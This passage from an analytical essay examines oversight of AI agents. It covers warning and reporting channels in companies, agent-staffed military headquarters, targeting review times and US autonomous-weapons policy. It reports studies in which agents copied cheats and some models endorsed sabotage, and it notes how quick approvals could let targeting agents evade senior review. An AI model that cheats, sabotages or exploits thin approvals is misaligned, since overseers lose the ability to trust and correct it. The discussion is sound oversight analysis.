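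**A channel for objections.** Warnings between agents have the best experimental support. In one of Vaid's experiments, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing an unlabeled cheat. With one warning from an honest agent in the team chat, 12 cheated, and with two warnings, 2 did. After a warning, 20% cheated if the cheat was unlabeled, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it, so the timing of a warning matters a lot. Where the warning appears also matters, since a note in the shared record made almost no difference.

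The manufacturer could therefore hold an agent's work for objections before marking it as accepted, and remove rejected work from the shared record. Nobody has yet tested removing rejected work, though Vaid suggests doing so. If the system has already accepted a cheat, it should report the reversal when it changes the decision. In Vaid's study, one line about a reversal after an audit cut copying from 96% to 68%.

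Warnings to other agents won't stop a dishonest director, so agents and staff also need a way to reach someone the director doesn't control. The payment agent could send the auditor its concern about the 41 orders, along with any order it refused. The director should not be able to read or delete these messages, or switch off the channel. Staff need protection from retaliation, and the company should stop the director from replacing the agent while the auditor investigates. A recognised channel may also make worse forms of dissent, such as sabotage, less likely, since some of the models in Gundlach's test endorsed sabotage to prevent perceived threats from AI. None of these studies tested whether such a channel catches abuses, or how many false alarms the auditor would have to read.

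A company could require several people to take part in decisions that make later objections harder, such as replacing the auditor, closing the reporting channel or giving one executive control of all the agents' instructions. If each person has an independent 50% chance of objecting to an abuse, five people give a 97% chance that at least one will object. If each has only a 5% chance, it takes 59 people to reach 95%. Choosing people who can safely object is therefore more useful than adding signatures.

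The executive who benefits from a decision shouldn't choose the people who review it. The company could draw five reviewers at random from a larger group of senior staff and board members, give them the original documents, and let any one of them send the decision to the full board. The reviewers should also carry out part of the decision themselves, because people who only sign may know as little as the finance officer with 36 seconds per payment. No trial has shown what the right number of reviewers is. This rule will sometimes delay a good decision, but a week's delay is acceptable for the few decisions that could remove everyone else's chance to object.

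## Military headquarters with fewer officers and more agents

A company can take a week to review a big decision, but a military headquarters may have only minutes before its target moves or an enemy missile lands. Nobody can undo a strike on the wrong building. Headquarters also have long approval chains, and some researchers and officers want agents to do much of the work of the staff who run them.

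### What a staff does before a strike

The commander of a large force can't keep track of the enemy, the ammunition, the fuel and the weather alone. A staff of officers collects this information, uses it to draft a few possible plans, and writes the orders once the commander picks one. In US and NATO headquarters, numbered sections divide the work. J1 handles personnel, J2 intelligence, J3 current operations, J4 logistics, J5 future plans, J6 communications, J7 training, J8 budgets and J9 relations with civilian agencies and partner nations.

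The details vary between operations, but a planned US strike typically goes through these steps:

1. Intelligence analysts establish what the target is, and how recent and reliable the evidence is.
2. Operations planners check that hitting it serves the commander's aims, choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians.
3. A military lawyer advises whether the strike complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the force's own limits on when it may shoot. The target must be a military one, and the expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage.
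4. A commander with authority over that kind of target approves or refuses the strike. If planners expect more civilian harm, the decision usually goes to someone more senior.

When troops are under fire, a much more junior officer may decide within minutes.

The lawyer only advises the commander, who is responsible for the decision. The analyst, the planner and the lawyer check different things but depend on the same evidence. If the analyst mistakes a clinic for a barracks, the planner and the lawyer may both reason correctly from that mistake without catching it.

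### Three designs for a smaller staff

*Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a July 2025 report by Jensen and Strohmeyer for the think tank CSIS (Center for Strategic and International Studies), argues that this inherited "Napoleonic" staff is too slow for modern war. Headquarters have added officers to handle more information, and then have to coordinate those officers. Large headquarters are also easy to find. Jensen's Defense One article *AI is about to reshape command structures* gives the example of Ukraine, where command posts that stay in one place are vulnerable to precision artillery, missiles and drones.

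The Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) supported the study financially. Strohmeyer is director of agentic warfare and strategy at Scale AI, which sells planning software to the military and would benefit if headquarters relied on agents.

The report describes three designs, each based on a different sociologist's ideas about how people and organisations produce knowledge:

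| Design | What the agents do | What the people do |
|---|---|---|
| Networked | Each function, such as intelligence or logistics, has its own agent, and the agents pass results directly to each other | A small team in each function reviews its agent's conclusions for the commander |
| Relational | Competing teams of agents each run a whole planning cycle within seconds | The commander or a few officers give the teams tasks and choose between their plans |
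| Adaptive | A planning agent drafts options, and operations agents revise them as supplies, readiness and enemy movements change | A small staff guides the planning agent, and the commander steers the staff and decides |

For example, if a commander expects an attack, intelligence officers in the Networked staff and their agent work out what the enemy might do. The result goes directly to the agent for artillery and missiles, which selects areas to hit and checks the ammunition. In the Relational staff, the commander tells one team of agents to plan a defence and another to plan an early strike, then compares the plans. In the Adaptive staff, officers and the planning agent draw on past battles to plan a defence along a ridge and a river, and the operations agents adjust it to the fuel and troops available.

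Jensen and Strohmeyer acknowledge that the Networked staff could fail if the links between its agents broke, and that its human reviews might slow it down. The Relational staff relies on a commander experienced enough to ask the right questions. That commander would also choose from options agents had prepared, like the plant manager with her shortlist.

They prefer the Adaptive staff because its two feedback loops, one between people and agents and one among the agents, let the plan change with events. This also makes approval harder, because the plan the commander approved at nine o'clock may not be the one the agents are following at ten. Someone would have to define in advance which changes are big enough to need fresh approval.

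### Language models as judges

To compare the designs, the researchers loaded more than 200 texts on sociology, military history, and US and Chinese doctrine into Donovan, Scale AI's planning platform. They then gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude the same series of prompts. The models described how each sociologist's ideas might reshape a staff, listed the strengths and weaknesses of the result, and assessed how it would cope with three Chinese campaigns: a blockade, a wave of strikes on important targets, and a landing. All three models' answers favored the Adaptive staff. In three workshops in winter 2024, groups of about ten officers, each with over ten years' experience, discussed these answers.

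Jensen and Strohmeyer rightly call the results "only illustrative", because a language model's assessment of an organisation can't show how fast the real organisation would plan or how often it would make mistakes. The three models may also have reached the same conclusion through shared errors, since they worked from the same texts and prompts. The report's finding that smaller staffs produced more viable options faster than larger ones needs the same caution. Jensen's article for Defense One is less careful. It says the Adaptive design outperformed the alternatives in each test, and a reader could easily assume the tests involved real staffs.

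The report's main recommendation is better than its evidence. Jensen and Strohmeyer want several years of wargames between competing staff designs, with annual reports to Congress. One of those designs should be today's staff with the same AI tools, because otherwise nobody could tell whether an improvement came from the tools or from the new structure.

They also concede that officers who leave planning to agents could miss what they would learn by making plans themselves. This may be the strongest objection to the smaller staff, because the same officers are supposed to take over when an enemy attack cuts the network. If a headquarters had gone from 100 officers to 20, those 20 would have to do the work of 100 with little recent practice. The manufacturer has a similar problem if it withdraws its payment agent's mandate, but it can hire an accounting firm.

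### Two exercises at the Army War College

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises in July 2025 in which officers used Donovan. Donovan ran on GPT-4o, a much weaker model than those available now.

The exercise on 18 July was a wargame about the Pacific. Because of earlier experience, the organisers had discouraged one team from using AI at the start. As soon as the rules allowed it, the team asked Donovan for a solution. The plan looked valid but didn't account for limits on resources, and the players took half an hour to notice. Even then, one of them defended it, saying "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team nearly lost the game because of the delay. They attribute the delay to anchoring, in which people stay too close to the first answer they see.

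In the exercise on 1 July, student strategists had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final policy was far less aggressive than the AI's first recommendation. Neither the students nor the AI brought up Taiwan, which the scenario hadn't mentioned but the lead facilitator thought they should have considered.

Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI can't reason about unprecedented situations. The Taiwan exercise only weakly supports this, since the students missed the same thing. The anchoring is more worrying because it is a problem with people, which a better model may not fix. Officers who have seen an AI give fifty good plans have less reason to look for faults in the next one.

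Both exercises are anecdotes, as Wilcox and Metcalf acknowledge, and neither had a comparison group. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a more favourable report from Breaking Defense, a trade publication. Planning teams reportedly completed mission analysis 36% faster, with output at least as good as that of control groups. The summary doesn't name the organisation that ran the test, and it promotes an eBook from Scale AI. If the result holds up, it would support giving planners an AI tool, but mission analysis comes well before anyone approves a strike.

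Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that planners think about a problem before consulting AI and that training include making the models fail. Both practices are easy enough to adopt without waiting for better evidence.

### Stating the purpose and leaving the means open

Armed forces already have a way to act quickly without asking for approval at every step. Under *mission command*, a commander states the intent and the limits, and subordinates choose the means. The idea comes from the Prussian army of about 150 years ago. NATO has made it its command philosophy, though Western armies differ in how far they practise it.

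Suppose a captain has orders to hold a bridge until noon so that a convoy can cross. If the last truck crosses at ten, the captain can withdraw, because the order has served its purpose. If the convoy turns back at ten, the captain may have to guess what the commander would now want. A captain who had been told only to hold the bridge until noon couldn't make either decision well.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) think that the "meaningful human control" often called for in debates about autonomous weapons assumes a machine with little autonomy and a person who micromanages it. They expect people to move from controlling machines to commanding them as the machines become more autonomous. They examine whether machines can meet the principles of mission command, which include trust, shared understanding, disciplined initiative and acceptance of risk. For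 several principles their answer is "Yes and No", because it depends on the machine's capabilities and its role alongside people.

The written part of mission command seems to transfer well to agents. A statement of purpose with limits is close to an agent's mandate, and helps the agent handle unexpected cases better than a list of permitted actions would. Trust is harder to carry over. In the Australian doctrine that Hepworth and colleagues use, trust is mutual between commander and subordinate and depends on competence in the assigned task. A commander may know how a captain behaves when tired, frightened or short of ammunition, but an agent's test record covers only the situations that somebody thought to test.

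Wilcox and Metcalf reject the transfer altogether. They ask what happens when a unit succeeds locally and is tempted to pursue a new goal, or when it can't continue without taking reserves from its neighbours. Human subordinates also get these decisions wrong. An agent's mandate could require it to ask the commander in both cases, but it can't do so if the enemy is jamming the radio.

Singapore's framework recommends that a business agent refuse by default when it cannot reach its approver. On a battlefield, that rule would let the enemy stop an agent by jamming its communications link. If the agent carries on instead, nobody can correct it. A limit on time and place is a reasonable compromise. An agent might keep guarding one stretch of river until six o'clock, then stop unless it has heard from its commander. The time limit depends on how quickly civilians could enter the area, as well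 as how long the jamming might last.

### Ten seconds for each target

*Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, June 2026) describes a tool that would speed up the targeting work. A headquarters doesn't have to approve options as fast as the tool produces them, but proposals can pile up. If a tool produced one option every ten seconds, a headquarters would receive 360 an hour. If a lawyer had to spend five minutes advising on each, one lawyer would get through 12 an hour, and the headquarters would need 30 lawyers to keep up. These rates are assumptions, not measurements.

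A lawyer can read a description and a recommendation in ten seconds, but she probably can't also open the images, check when they were taken and ask who else is in the building. The commander would therefore learn very little from her agreement, even if she had none of the approval fatigue that affects programmers.

Witnesses told Congress at a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, because AI leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The article also links to coverage of a deadly strike on a school in Iran, but that doesn't establish that AI played any part in choosing the target.

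There is also a serious case for speed. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of US Air Force special operations, credited an AI tool with saving many aircraft in the 2026 campaign against Iran, according to *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026). A tool can protect aircraft without choosing targets, so this isn't direct evidence for faster strike approvals. But delay can kill, because a missile launcher that drives away during a legal review may fire on a city an hour later.

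To see what is at stake, suppose an agent proposes 100 strikes on mobile launchers. Of these, 95 are real, and each could leave at any moment but stays for 15 minutes on average. The other five are farm buildings that the agent has mistaken for hidden launchers. An analyst needs ten minutes for each case, a lawyer five and the commander two. Together they catch 80% of the mistakes, while the commander alone catches 10%. If there are enough staff to avoid a queue, the average results are:

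| Review | Time | Launchers still there when approved (of 95) | Farm buildings approved (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst, then lawyer, then commander | 17 minutes | 31 | 1 |
| Analyst and lawyer at the same time, then commander | 12 minutes | 43 | 1 |
| Commander alone | 2 minutes | 83 | 4.5 |

Without the analyst and the lawyer, the force could hit about 52 more launchers, but it would also approve three or four more strikes on farms. Whether a commander should accept this depends on what the launchers would do and who is on the farms. The law of war requires feasible precautions in each attack, so a better average doesn't excuse a careless strike, though what is feasible depends on the time available.

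If the 95 real targets were bunkers, they would all still be there after 17 minutes, so the short review would save time but lead to more strikes on farms. There is a reasonable case for a very short review when the target is an incoming missile or a launcher about to leave, but hardly any when the targets are a list of buildings.

Letting the analyst and the lawyer work at the same time saves five minutes without skipping a check, though the lawyer may have to start again if the analyst finds something new. Much of the checking can also be done before a launcher appears. Analysts can map schools, hospitals and farms, and lawyers can settle which kinds of target are allowed in which areas. The commander then has two minutes to decide whether this launcher fits those rules. The maps need frequent updates, because a barracks can become a shelter.

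Commanders still typically approve strikes individually, even when the strikes are fast. Bondar and Mande report in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) that drones conduct about 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine. A typical mission there has a commander who decides whether to attack, a pilot, someone watching the sensors and an engineer. Hitting one target with one small drone takes three to six people, and Bondar and Mande see software as the only way to reduce that number. If they are right, armies should automate the commander's decision last, because automating it would save one person but remove the mission's only approval.

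### What US policy requires

US policy doesn't require a person to approve every strike. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't specify what level is appropriate. A weapon must also finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop the attack or request the operator's input.

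The directive's most demanding approvals apply to kinds of weapon, not to individual strikes. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the forces receive it. Both groups include the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A later version with substantially different algorithms, targets or operating environments may need both reviews again.

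Some weapons are exempt from this senior review. One exemption covers systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided an operator supervises them and they aim at objects such as missiles. Another covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected.

Targeting agents could avoid the senior review through the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons. If a commander approves each target that an agent proposes, a person has formally selected it, even if the approval took two seconds. Software that only recommends targets may not count as a weapon system, in which case the directive doesn't cover it. Bondar and Mande want the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that selects and engages targets without further human intervention. That would close part of the gap, but a two-second approval would still count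 as intervention. Requiring commanders to look at information besides the agent's recommendation would do more. California already expects this of anyone who reviews an automated loan decision, and it seems strange to expect less of someone approving a strike.

The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, issued on 5 June 2026, gave the department 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews after that. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending, and it is unclear whether the department met the September deadline. A Senate panel has also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

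The memorandum also affects who can stop an agent. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises it as requiring contracts to prevent vendors from disabling mission-critical systems without federal approval. This is sensible because a company shouldn't be able to switch off a headquarters during a battle. But a vendor that discovers a dangerous fault may have to wait for permission, so the headquarters needs its own stop switch and someone on duty authorised to use it.

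Commanders also need test results before they can decide how much to trust an agent, and the Pentagon's responsible-AI office is short-staffed. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports on an October review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). By February 2026 the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts. In April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete. The department's working council on responsible AI didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, because officials had other priorities.

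The GAO's findings don't show that any particular weapon is unsafe, and other parts of the department also test weapons. But the responsible-AI office is part of the CDAO, which supported the CSIS study. Jensen and Strohmeyer want the CDAO to run the experiments with smaller staffs. The department should fill the seven empty posts before it relies on those experiments to cut officers from a headquarters.
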